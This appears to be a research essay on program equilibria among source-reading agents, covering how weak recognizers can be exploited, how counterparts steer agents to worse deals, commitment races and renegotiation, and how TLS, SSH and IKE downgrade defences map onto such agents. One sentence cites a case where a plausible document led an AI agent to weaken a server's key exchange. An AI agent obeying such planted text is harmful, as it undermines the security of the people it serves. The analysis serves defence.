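The order of the tests can matter if an early test can lead to defection. *yet more modal combat* proposes an agent with a weak and a strong proof system. The agent defects if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only the strong system proves it, and defects if neither does. Against CooperateBot, the weak system finds the short proof, so the agent defects and gets 4. If it tried the strong system first, it would cooperate and get 3. This is not a multi-scheme agent, because passing one of its tests leads to defection.

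A designer could protect the weak recognizer with an early test of this kind, making A defect as soon as it proves that the other program defects. DefectBot would then fail, with or without the comment. But an attacker can write a program whose defection is hard to prove.

### Falling back when a search is undecided

Consider a version of A that uses its weak recognizer only if it can't prove anything about the other program:

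```
def agent(other):
    if proof(k, "other cooperates with agent"):
        return "cooperate"
    if proof(k, "other defects against agent"):
        return "defect"
    if "approved" in other:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here k is the length of the longest proof that A considers. A search is undecided if neither statement has a proof within that limit. Some honest programs are too complicated to analyse and leave the search undecided, which is why a designer might want the fallback. The claim about soundness still applies if "undecided and approved" counts as one recognizer. That recognizer is unsound if even one program that defects against A is both undecided and approved.

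An attacker can produce one just by padding a program. In the formal system of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. Suppose k is 10,000 characters. The attacker takes DefectBot, adds the comment "approved" and fills another comment with 20,000 random characters. A statement about this exact program has to specify its text, and random text cannot be described much more briefly. Any proof that the program defects is therefore longer than 10,000 characters. A finds no proof either way and cooperates because the program contains the word "approved".

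In POODLE, the browser retried with an older protocol version after any failure, so an attacker could trigger the fallback by dropping messages. Here the attacker triggers A's fallback in a similar way by padding a defecting program, because A can't distinguish it from an honest program that is hard to analyse.

A could remove comments before searching, but the attacker could then put the padding into a table that the program reads and ignores. A better defence is to increase the search limit for longer programs, as the agents in Critch do. If the limit grows with the square of the program's length, 20,000 characters of padding raise it from 10,000 to about 400 million. The proof that the program defects would probably fit within that limit, although A might take far too long to find it.

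Even this defence fails in theory against a short program that is difficult to analyse. Suppose the attacker submits the following, with the word "approved" in a comment:

```
def short_defector(other):
    if proof(10**50, "0 = 1"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

This program searches proofs of up to 10^50 characters for a contradiction in the formal system and defects if it finds none. If the system is consistent, the program always defects. To prove that it defects, A would have to prove that no contradiction appears within 10^50 characters. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a proof that no contradiction appears within n characters needs at least n^c characters, for some constant c above 0. If c were 0.1, A's proof would need about 100,000 characters. The program is only about 100 characters long, so adding the square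 of its length to A's limit would raise the limit from 10,000 to only 20,000.

This program's search would take far too long in practice, but the rules of the game require only that the program halt eventually. A practical attacker would need a program that runs quickly but resists analysis. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. If A met agents built on such networks, most of its searches would probably be undecided, and A would make most of its decisions using its supposed last resort.

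A time limit gives attackers another opening. If A stops searching after ten seconds, an attacker can slow the search by sending A's computer other work at the same time. The search might then fail even for a plain DefectBot that A would normally have caught.

The extreme case is an agent that cooperates with every undecided program. Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, the reverse of DUPOC, and leave open what happens when the two meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* answers the question for its own formal system, where DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates whenever their search limits are equal.

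The proof uses a symmetry between DUPOC and CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. The axioms treat the two words alike, so swapping them in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore always choose opposite actions against each other, which means one must exploit the other. DUPOC can't be the victim, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. So CUPOD gets 0 and DUPOC gets 4, although nobody designed DUPOC to exploit anyone.

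The simplest safe rule is to treat an undecided search as a rejection. Critch points out that the bounded DUPOC stays unexploitable because it does this. A fallback is also harmless if the last test is sound for A, such as a check that the other program is an exact copy of A.

### Random recognizers add up

A recognizer taken from the epsilon-grounded Fair Bot is not strictly sound, because with probability ε it accepts any program, even DefectBot. For such recognizers, it is more useful to ask how often A cooperates with a defector than whether it ever does.

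Suppose A supports three simulation schemes from different designers, each with ε = 0.05. If each recognizer uses a separate random number, A rejects DefectBot only if all three do, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%. A therefore cooperates with DefectBot 14.3% of the time, compared with 5% for each scheme alone.

This affects A's relations with PrudentBot, which checks how its counterpart treats DefectBot. To allow for random programs, Oesterheld has PrudentBot require a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least some threshold θ. Oesterheld's Proposition 10 says that PrudentBot refuses an epsilon-grounded Fair Bot if θ is greater than 1 − ε and cooperates with it if θ is smaller. (The statement of the proposition counts the borderline case θ = 1 − ε as a refusal, but the proof and the paper's main theorem count it as cooperation.)

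Proposition 10 concerns a program with a single ε, but the same reasoning works for A if ε is replaced by the total probability that A cooperates unconditionally. With θ = 0.9, the results are:

| Random schemes in A | How often A cooperates with DefectBot | DefectBot's average payoff | PrudentBot's action towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.15 | cooperates |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1.29 | cooperates |
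| 3 | 14.3% | 1.43 | defects |

When A has one or two schemes, A and PrudentBot each get 3. When A adds a third, PrudentBot defects, even though it would cooperate if A used any one of the three alone. A then gets 0.86 on average, and PrudentBot gets 1.43.

The increase in DefectBot's payoff matters much less than PrudentBot's threshold, which A would reach first. Defecting against A becomes more profitable than cooperating only if A cooperates unconditionally more than two thirds of the time, which would take 22 such schemes.

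A designer can avoid the accumulation by drawing one random number at the start and using it for all three recognizers. A then cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time, however many schemes it supports. The designer could instead reduce ε to about 1.7% for each scheme, which gives the same total, but the simulations then take longer because each call is less likely to end the chain. When two copies of A meet and each tries its recognizers in turn, the average chain grows from 20 calls to about 59.

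Running all three simulations to the end before deciding would be worse. Each copy of A would start an average of 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 new simulations, each of which would start 2.85 more, so the process might never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes the same problem in three-player games, where each program has to simulate two others. Its solution is for all the simulations to share a sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets the maximum depth, and each simulation receives a shorter remainder of the sequence, so the process ends with probability 1.

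### A sound recognizer can cost A a partner

PrudentBot might also refuse A for reasons other than random numbers. In *is there only one fairbot*, a commenter describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it.

When PrudentBot checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, it assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. That assumption is enough to prove that an ordinary FairBot defects. To prove the same of the variant, PrudentBot's system would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

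Suppose A contains the repaired DUPOC recognizer, and its designer adds this variant as a second recognizer, whose question is also about A. Both are sound, so A remains unexploitable. With the DUPOC recognizer alone, A and PrudentBot cooperate and get 3 each. After the addition, PrudentBot can no longer prove that A defects against DefectBot, so it defects. A's searches then find no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and each gets 1. The new recognizer lowers A's payoff in this encounter by 2, even though it accepts no defectors.

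Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use a stronger system for its check on DefectBot, which lets it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. One more consistency axiom would be enough here. But only PrudentBot's designer can make that change, so all A's designer can do is leave out the new recognizer.

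## Steering an agent to a worse form of cooperation

An agent can lose out even if every program it accepts cooperates with it. When two parties can cooperate in several ways, one way may give the agent less than another, and a counterpart who profits from the difference has a reason to offer only the one that is worse for the agent.

The schemes described so far don't create this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whenever two of the programs that Oesterheld compares cooperate, each player gets 3, so an agent that supports several of these schemes gets the same payoff whichever recognizer accepts. When an agent's schemes divide the gains differently, its payoff depends on which recognizer accepts.

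### Two schemes, two divisions

Suppose agent A and counterpart B each name scheme S1, scheme S2 or neither. If they name the same scheme, they get its payoffs. Otherwise they have no agreement.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 5 |
| S2 | 3 | 7 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 |

A has a recognizer for each scheme and tries the better one first:

```
def agent(other):
    if accepts_S1(other):
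        return "S1"
    if accepts_S2(other):
        return "S2"
    return "neither"
```

Both recognizers are sound for the whole agent, so no defector can exploit A. But B's designer, who has working code for both schemes, reads A's program and sees that it accepts S2. The designer then submits a version of B that contains only S2. A finds no S1 in B's code, moves on to S2 and accepts. A gets 3 instead of 5, and B gets 7 instead of 5.

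A reads exactly the code that B runs, so nobody has deceived A about the program it faces. But the designer has left out the scheme that A would have preferred. A's order of preference doesn't help, since A can only rank the schemes that B shows.

### Is this a downgrade?

This case is closer to a downgrade than exploitation is. A defector supports no form of cooperation, so it and its victim have no better option in common. Here both sides could have used S1. If Nego, the function that gives the correct mode for two configurations, returns S1 for A and B, they have ended up in the wrong mode.

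Nego can return S1 if B's configuration includes every scheme that B's designer has ready. If the configuration includes only what the submitted program supports, Nego can return only S2, and the negotiation has worked correctly. The definition in Bhargavan and colleagues favours the narrower reading, because it takes each party's configuration as given and concerns interference by somebody on the network.

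The result also depends on whose ranking Nego follows. S2 is worse than S1 only for A, whereas an attacker who forces a weak cipher on a TLS connection harms both the client and the server. If B's preferences decide, as the server's do in Dowling and Stebila's model of TLS, S2 is the correct result even when both sides show both schemes. Nego could also return S1 and S2 as equally acceptable, in which case neither outcome would be a downgrade.

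B could make the opposite complaint, since B gets 5 instead of 7 if A supports both schemes but shows only S1. So "worse" in this section means worse for A.

### When accepting S2 pays

Some counterparts that show only S2 have no other scheme. If A refuses them, it gets 2 instead of 3. The others also support S1 but leave it out because they expect A to accept S2. If they had expected A to refuse, they would have shown S1, and A would have got 5.

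Let p be the share of counterparts showing only S2 that have nothing else. A's average payoff against this group is:

```
A accepts S2:   3
A refuses S2:   2p + 5(1 - p) = 5 - 3p
```

Accepting is better if 3 is greater than 5 − 3p, which is true when p is greater than two thirds. If half of the group has nothing else, A gets 3.5 on average by refusing. If four fifths have nothing else, A gets only 2.6 and should accept.

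The calculation makes several assumptions:

- A can't tell the two kinds of counterpart apart.
- The counterparts' designers know A's policy before they submit their programs.
- Every designer who has S1 would show it rather than end up with no agreement.
- A cares only about its average payoff.
- The share p is the same whether A accepts S2 or not.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose A meets 100 counterparts, 60 with both schemes and 40 with only S2. While A refuses S2, the 60 show S1, and A gets 60 × 5 + 40 × 2 = 380. A's designer notices that every counterpart showing only S2 has no other scheme, so p appears to be 100%. The designer therefore adds S2 and expects A to get 60 × 5 + 40 × 3 = 420.

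But now each of the 60 can gain 2 by leaving out S1. If they all do, A gets 3 from everyone, or 300 in total, which is 80 less than before it supported S2. A breaks even if 20 of the 60 leave out S1, because 60 counterparts then show only S2 and 40 of them, or two thirds, really do support nothing else. A designer who measures p before adding S2, when counterparts don't yet have this reason to leave out S1, will overestimate what the new scheme is worth.

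### The folk theorem

One might hope that game theory would single out S1 as the outcome that rational players reach. A theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004 suggests otherwise. Game theorists call it a folk theorem, the usual name for results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it, players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. (The theorem restricts the available programs to avoid problems with programs that never halt.)

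Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can get when the other players try to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the example, either party can limit the other's payoff to 2 by naming neither scheme. The payoffs from S1, S2 and even no agreement meet both conditions.

Both players can make S2 an equilibrium by submitting a version of Cooperate with Copies that names S2 if the other player's program is a copy and names neither scheme otherwise. A then gets 3 by submitting this program and 2 by submitting anything else. The same construction works for S1.

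The range of equilibria is wider still if the players can randomise together. If they use one coin that both can see to choose between S1 and S2, their payoffs average 4 and 6. If each tosses a separate coin, they name different schemes half the time and average only 3 and 4. Fortnow notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) that Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such coordinated play in a more general model of commitment.

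Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has unequal equilibria. If A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, A averages 1.5 and B averages 3.5. Both payoffs exceed the minimax payoff of 1, so some pair of programs produces this outcome in equilibrium. If an agent supported a scheme with this unequal split as well as the usual schemes, a counterpart could steer it to that outcome.

These results don't require the programs to be exact copies of each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation-based programs with a shared source of random numbers can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. A designer who switches to these more robust programs still has to decide which division of the payoffs to aim for.

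### Commitment races

If several divisions are possible, the result may depend on who commits first. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this for agents that choose solely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about if resisting would leave it worse off, so each agent has a reason to commit before the other does. Which agent is "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, and not necessarily on clock time.

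In the example, if B's designer commits to a program that supports only S2, and A's designer finds out before writing A, A's best reply is to accept S2 and get 3. If A's designer commits to S1 first, B's best reply is to accept S1 and get 5. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, they reach no agreement and each gets 2.

This can also happen without greed. The same post describes a hypothetical case in which two agents each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over no agreement. The other objects to demands above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most each could gain. When the agents meet years later, they go to war.

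The two standards also disagree about S1 and S2, assuming that A and B can use a shared lottery to choose between them:

| Standard | A gets | B gets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | The gains are 3 and 3, and no other division has a product above 9. |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.25 | 5.75 | Each gets three quarters of its largest possible gain, which is 3 for A and 5 for B. |

If A insists on the first standard and B on the second, both drop to 2 over a difference of 0.75.

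*The Commitment Races problem* presents its claims as tentative, and proposed solutions are tentative too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that its solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

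### What renegotiation guarantees

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for a way to limit the damage when commitments conflict. In one of their examples, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives their owners payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner thinks the other's program will probably yield to a fixed demand, so each submits a program that always picks their own favourite slot. Each choice is the best given that belief, but the programs pick different slots and both owners get 0.

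A renegotiation program adds a second procedure to an ordinary program, which becomes its default:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it sticks to the default result.

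The two assistants could both propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, so that each owner gets 1 instead of 0. Adding this procedure to both programs is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that sometimes makes a player better off and never makes one worse off, whatever the defaults are. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea for players who send delegates to act for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

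The players still have to choose the same improvement, which could lead to the same disagreement as before. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for both players.

Adding an outcome to such a set carries the same risk as supporting S2. The outcome helps against a counterpart who accepts nothing better, but the rule may also pick it against one who would have agreed to something better. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let a program's set depend on the other program, so that a player can offer the compromise only where it is needed.

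Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well in expectation by being willing to renegotiate to a certain minimum. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which no player could gain without another losing. In the example, S1 and S2 are both efficient, so the minimum is 3 for A and 5 for B.

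Suppose A's default is to insist on S1 and B's is to insist on S2, so they would get 2 each. A adds every outcome that gives B exactly 5 and A at least 3. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 3 and B at least 5. The only outcome they both add gives A 3 and B 5. A shared lottery can produce these payoffs on average, with a 1/6 chance of S1, a 1/2 chance of S2 and a 1/3 chance of no agreement.

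The theorem assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for renegotiating. Here, A must be certain that B won't withdraw an outcome in response to the outcomes A has added. This is plausible in the example because A's additions never give B more than 5, which B already gets from S1. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that if a player also offered outcomes better for the counterpart, the counterpart would have a reason to exclude that player's favourite outcome. A gives B this reason by accepting S2, where B gets 7.

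Renegotiation does not guarantee the rest of the gains. The guaranteed payoffs add up to 8, whereas S1 and S2 each produce 10. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may end up barely above the guaranteed minimum even after many rounds of renegotiation that each improve the result. This can happen if each player offers very little because it expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round.

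The guarantee also requires both programs to contain the procedure and to recognise it in each other. Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three settings and how hard it is in each to decide whether such an improvement exists. It gives efficient algorithms for some cases and shows that others are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

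### Refusing S2 is also a demand

One objection to refusing S2 is that the refusal is itself hard bargaining. B's designer may sincerely consider S2 fair, perhaps because B contributes more to the joint work. If A then accepts only S1, it puts the same pressure on B that it wants to escape. If B's designer has also firmly committed to S2, both sides get 2, whereas A would have got 3 by accepting S2.

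However, accepting S2 from everyone rewards designers for leaving out S1. With the 100 counterparts above, A gets 300 in total if it always accepts S2, compared with 380 if it refuses. The objection is strongest against refusing S2 outright, and A has milder options.

One is to accept S2 only some of the time. If A accepts with probability q and otherwise names neither scheme, a counterpart that shows only S2 gets 7q + 2(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 5 it could get from S1 when q is below 60%. If q is 50%, the 60 counterparts that have both schemes do better by showing S1. The 40 that have only S2 give A an average of 2.5 each, so A's total rises to 60 × 5 + 40 × 2.5 = 400.

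A can also refuse S2 but offer to renegotiate to an outcome that gives A 3 and B 5. A then gets as much as it would from S2, while B gets no more than it would from S1 and so gains nothing by hiding S1. If all 40 counterparts with only S2 could renegotiate, A would get 420 in total. But a legacy counterpart written before anyone thought of renegotiation would still reach no agreement with A.

These policies can change what a counterpart shows only if the counterpart's designer knows about them in time. If B's designer has already committed to S2 without looking at A, A loses 1 by refusing and doesn't change B. Refusing may still benefit A in later encounters. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that when the stakes are low, even an agent concerned only with consequences will resist a bully, because giving in would invite more bullying. An agent that meets thousands of counterparts over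 small sums therefore has more reason to refuse S2 than one that faces a single, very important negotiation.

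## Which protocol defences work for source-reading agents

Five of the defences that protocol designers have developed against downgrade attacks have some equivalent for agents that read source code. A sixth defence depends on reading the counterpart's program, which ordinary protocols don't do. Our account of the protocol defences draws on published analysis, but the application to agents is our own.

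Agent A from an earlier example, which has a strong proof search and a weak test for the comment "approved", is useful for testing these defences. Three programs pass only the weak test: B, an honest program that an intermediary has altered; C, DefectBot with the comment added; and D, an honest legacy program.

An ideal defence would restore the strong test for B, reject C and still let A cooperate with D.

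### Authenticating the whole negotiation

In SSH, the client and server each send a random number and a full list of algorithms in order of preference. Each side then independently chooses an algorithm, roughly the first on the client's list that is also on the server's. The server signs a record that includes both lists, and a client that logs in with a public key signs the same record. If an attacker deletes an entry from the client's list, the server signs a record with the shortened list. The client finds that the signature doesn't match the list it sent and closes the connection.

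Bhargavan and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of a downgrade is at most the sum of three small chances: that two sessions happen to use the same random numbers, that he finds a collision in the hash function, and that he forges a signature. The strength of the key exchange doesn't appear in this sum. In TLS 1.2, by contrast, an attacker who breaks the key exchange in time can forge the MAC that protects the lists. (The proof assumes that the server insists on public keys. It doesn't cover an attacker who moves the client from a public key to a password.)

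Leaving a single item out of the MACs can undo their protection. IKEv1, an older protocol for setting up virtual private networks, has a mode in which the MACs cover the client's list but not the server's choice. An attacker can replace the choice in the server's reply with a weaker entry from the same list. If the attacker can break that entry's encryption, they can read the first messages the client sends.

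TLS 1.3 has the server sign the transcript, but an early version still allowed downgrades. Bhargavan and colleagues found three in draft 10, which dates from 2015:

1. Clients and servers would continue to support TLS 1.2. An attacker could move them to that version and proceed as in Logjam.
2. He could block every TLS 1.3 attempt until the client fell back to TLS 1.2, then attack that connection.
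3. A server may ask the client to start again with another Diffie-Hellman group. In draft 10, this request also restarted the transcript, so the signature didn't cover the earlier messages. Under some rules for choosing the group, an attacker could use this to move both sides to one they liked less.

A signature in TLS 1.3 can't help two parties who never use TLS 1.3, so it failed in the first two cases. Draft 11 included two changes that Bhargavan and colleagues designed with the TLS working group. The transcript now continues when the handshake restarts, and the server reports its highest supported version even when it agrees to an older one.

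The current standard adds checks on the restart. According to Rescorla, the client must verify that it had offered the group the server requested and had not already sent a key share for it. The client must also check that the server's final choice is that same group.

### Transcripts in the move to post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Nobody is known to have one, but an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later. Protocols are therefore adding post-quantum methods, which should resist such a computer. Many use a hybrid that derives one key from a classical secret and a post-quantum secret, so the key stays safe if either method remains secure. While peers also accept the classical method alone, an attacker can delete the hybrid from their lists of supported methods.

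Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, study small devices that use a hybrid without a full protocol such as TLS around it. They compare two ways to compute the key:

```
plain:  key = KDF(pq_secret, classical_secret)
bound:  key = KDF(label, pq_secret, classical_secret, H(transcript))
```

KDF is a function that turns secrets into a key, and H is a hash function. With the plain version, an attacker who deletes the post-quantum entries from both lists always succeeds, because the key doesn't depend on the lists. With the bound version, the two sides have different transcripts, so they compute different keys and the tag that confirms the key fails. For a 256-bit hash, Gupta and Rana put the attacker's chance of success below 2^-190, apart from the chance of forging a MAC. The extra hash adds about 11.8% to the computation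 but only 1.5% to the energy used when the radio is included.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't break any of the algorithms, including the classical one. It covers an attacker who records the traffic and waits for a quantum computer. An attacker who could already break the classical exchange during the handshake could compute both keys and forge the tag, much as the attacker does in Logjam.

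Signatures hold up better against such an attacker, provided that each side signs what it received as well as what it sent. In IKEv2, the successor to IKEv1, each side signs only the opening message it sent. Smyslov and Patton (2026), in *Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)*, describe an attacker who has stolen the client's signing key and can break the weak key exchange in real time:

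1. He deletes the strong method from the client's list.
2. The server chooses the weak method. He breaks it and obtains the session keys.
3. The client signs its original list. He replaces this with a signature over the shortened list.
4. The server accepts. Its own signature covers only its reply, so the client notices nothing.

Smyslov and Patton have both sides sign both opening messages. If an attacker shortens the client's list, the server's signature covers the shortened version, and the client ends the exchange. The attacker would need both signing keys to prevent this. The attacker also can't hide the server's support for the new rule, because the server announces it in every reply and signs the reply.

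The extension protects a connection only if both sides implement it. Smyslov and Patton argue that downgrade attacks mattered less when people could classify algorithms as secure or insecure and disable the insecure ones. During a migration, peers support old and new algorithms side by side for years. In August 2026, the extension was awaiting publication as a standard.

### Tying an agent's tests to the whole program

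Two agents could sign their negotiation in the same way. A signs its own program, the program it received as B's, and the name of the scheme it will use. B does the same. If an intermediary has altered B's code, B sees that A received a different program, and both can stop before they act. A must know B's public key beforehand, or the intermediary could replace the key along with the code.

Signatures don't stop C, because its owner can truthfully sign it. Protection against a counterpart has to come from what each test checks. Once the proof search looks for a proof about A's complete program, programs like OnlyDupoc can no longer pass it. But no such change can repair the "approved" test, which doesn't check how the other program behaves.

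The test should also specify the scheme. Of the two schemes with different payoffs, S1 gives A and its counterpart 5 each, while S2 gives A 3 and the counterpart 7. Naming different schemes gives them 2 each. If A names S1 after accepting a proof that the counterpart names some scheme, the counterpart may name S2, and both get 2 even though the proof was correct. A should instead look for a proof that the counterpart names S1.

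Legacy programs can't sign, because their designers didn't foresee the need. A therefore loses D as a partner if it requires signatures, but if it accepts unsigned programs, an intermediary can delete B's signature and pass B off as a legacy program. Tying the proof search to A excludes fewer partners than requiring signatures does. An old DUPOC can still pass, because it analyses whatever program it meets, including a new version of A.

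### Signalling a fallback

POODLE exploited browsers that retried with an older version after a failure. Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, let the browser tell the server that it is retrying. (Moeller is the Möller of the POODLE paper.) The signal works as follows:

1. The browser offers TLS 1.2, and an attacker drops the message.
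2. The browser retries with TLS 1.1. It adds TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV to its cipher list, a value that looks like a cipher suite but that no server can choose.
3. A server that supports TLS 1.2 sees that the browser has fallen back unnecessarily. It refuses the connection with an error.
4. A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.1 continues as usual.

The closing MAC covers the cipher list, so the attacker would have to forge the MAC to delete the signal unnoticed. The error doesn't prove an attack, since a bad connection can also make a browser fall back. Moeller and Langley therefore advise browsers that retry because of a bad connection to try their highest version again.

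Moeller and Langley recommend the signal but don't require it. A browser may leave it out while a new version is still causing problems, and an attacker can then force the browser down one version. The signal also can't protect data that a browser sends under False Start, before checking the server's MAC. RFC 8996 later made the signal obsolete.

A server that has TLS 1.3 enabled but agrees to TLS 1.2 signals this to the client by placing a fixed marker in its random number, as a Red Hat bug report explains. A client that had offered TLS 1.3 sees the marker and ends the handshake. The marker evolved from a version number that draft 11 of TLS 1.3 put in the same place. The TLS 1.2 signature covers the random numbers, so it also protects the marker. Old clients treat the marker as part of the random number.

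The proposal that Bhargavan and colleagues analysed leaves 24 bytes of the server's number random. By their formula, the chance that two of a trillion connections share these bytes is at most about one in 2^113. They prove that a client supporting old versions is then as well protected as one supporting only TLS 1.3. This holds only if both sides implement the changes, use only signed Diffie-Hellman and use their RSA keys only for signing. In RSA key exchange, a TLS 1.2 server doesn't sign its random number, so an attacker who can decrypt the client's secret during the handshake, as in the special form of DROWN, could remove the marker and forge the closing MAC.

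Some software got the marker wrong. A test in a Mozilla bug report showed that a server left it out when clients offered TLS 1.0 or 1.1. The server in Red Hat's report made the opposite mistake and set the marker on connections that used TLS 1.3.

Neither signal protects a client that accepts a forged signature. In *PQC Continuity*, Sheffer and Reddy (2026) consider websites that have both a classical and a post-quantum certificate. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge the classical signature and withhold the post-quantum certificate, and the client couldn't tell. Sheffer and Reddy propose that a server commit to supporting post-quantum certificates for a stated time. A client that has connected once remembers the commitment and refuses anything weaker until the commitment expires. In their slides, they call this a mitigation rather than a complete fix because it relies on the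 first connection being genuine.

*Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) proposes that wireless networks advertise a hybrid method in the messages that announce their presence. This design has the same gap at the first connection, because these messages aren't authenticated before a device first connects. An attacker can therefore delete the hybrid option, let the device connect to the real network with the classical method, and record the exchange. The design's later checks protect the first connection only if the device already knows that the network supports the hybrid method.

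Agents that exchange messages before they act could use a fallback signal too. A would tell B that the proof search had failed and it was about to use the weak test. B, which knows that its real program passes the strong test, would object. D would ignore a signal it didn't understand, so A could still cooperate with it. But C has no reason to object, since it wants A to use the weak test.

Remembering past interactions helps somewhat more. If B has used S1 with A before, A can refuse S2 from B for some agreed period. B's designer then gains nothing by removing S1 from the next version. However, the designer could submit the new version under another name, and a designer who plans to hide S1 from the start would never agree to such a period.

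### Disabling weak options

Bhargavan and colleagues build their definition around a property they consider desirable in any deployed protocol: to prevent an attack on one mode, "it is sufficient to deactivate the configurations that lead to its negotiation". Several real protocols lacked this property. FREAK worked on browsers that no longer offered export RSA, because their code still accepted a message from that mode. In DROWN, switching off SSL 2.0 on a web server didn't help if a mail server with the same key still supported it.

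The most thorough version is to build a system without any weak option. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) does this in a design for protecting small companies' cloud data, with one post-quantum method for exchanging keys, one cipher and one kind of signature. An attacker can't push the parties towards a weaker method because the software contains none. This is easier for a closed system, where one design determines what every client uses, than for a browser that has to reach servers all over the world.

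*An ETSI GS QKD compliant TLS implementation* (2025) makes the opposite choice. It modifies a TLS library to use keys from quantum key distribution, which exchanges keys through quantum signals. The modified client can still connect to an ordinary TLS server, and an attacker might force it to do so. The paper calls this an acceptable compromise while the method is new, and notes that users who need strict protection can disable ordinary TLS. Similarly, Smyslov and Patton say that disabling weak methods is feasible if an operator already knows the other side supports a strong one.

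A disabled option can also come back. In *Nothing Breaks*, a plausible document led an AI agent to weaken a server's key exchange, and the attack also worked on a real OpenSSH configuration file.

For agent A, disabling the weak option means deleting the "approved" test. These are the payoffs, with A's first:

| Counterpart | With the "approved" test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| B, whose code an intermediary altered | 3, 3 | 4, 0 if B doesn't know about the alteration |
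| C, a defector with the comment | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| D, a legacy program | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Of the six defences, only the deletion stops A from using the weak test in all three cases, including the case of D, where the weak test was working as intended.

The first row shows a danger that TLS doesn't have. When an attacker blocks a TLS handshake, neither side gets a connection. Here A rejects the altered program, but B believes that A has read B's real code and will cooperate, so B cooperates and gets 0. To prevent this, the agents would have to sign the programs they received, so that B finds out about the alteration before it acts.

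Deleting a test also changes A's code, so programs that recognise A by comparing its code with a stored copy will reject the new version, but a program that searches for proofs can analyse the new version.

### Separate keys for each mode

DROWN depended on an RSA key that two protocols shared. Bhargavan and colleagues call using a separate key for every mode an extreme measure, and they consider a proof that assumes it somewhat unrealistic. A milder rule is to use a key only in modes with strong algorithms, but clients must know the rule and refuse anything else.

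A simpler alternative is to keep one key and label what it signs. Smyslov and Patton's extension to IKEv2 puts eight zero bytes in front of the data it signs. In the old format, the data begins with an identifier that is never zero, so nobody can present a signature in one format as a signature in the other. This protection applies only within IKEv2. Smyslov and Patton warn that an attacker, who can still influence some of the text that each side signs, might try to use the signature in another protocol with the same key.

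For agents, the equivalent is evidence that counts under only one scheme. Suppose an auditor signs some statements that a program cooperates with A and others that a program halts within a second. If the signature covers only the program's text, C's owner can ask the auditor to certify that DefectBot halts within a second, which is true, and then present the signature to A as a certificate of cooperation. A cooperates and gets 0, even though the auditor made no mistake. The auditor could prevent this by using a separate key for each kind of statement or by labelling the kind in the signed text.

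Labels that name both programs and the scheme also stop an intermediary from reusing evidence from an earlier encounter. But old certificates have no labels, so A must either refuse honest legacy programs that rely on them or remain exposed to the attacks that labels prevent.

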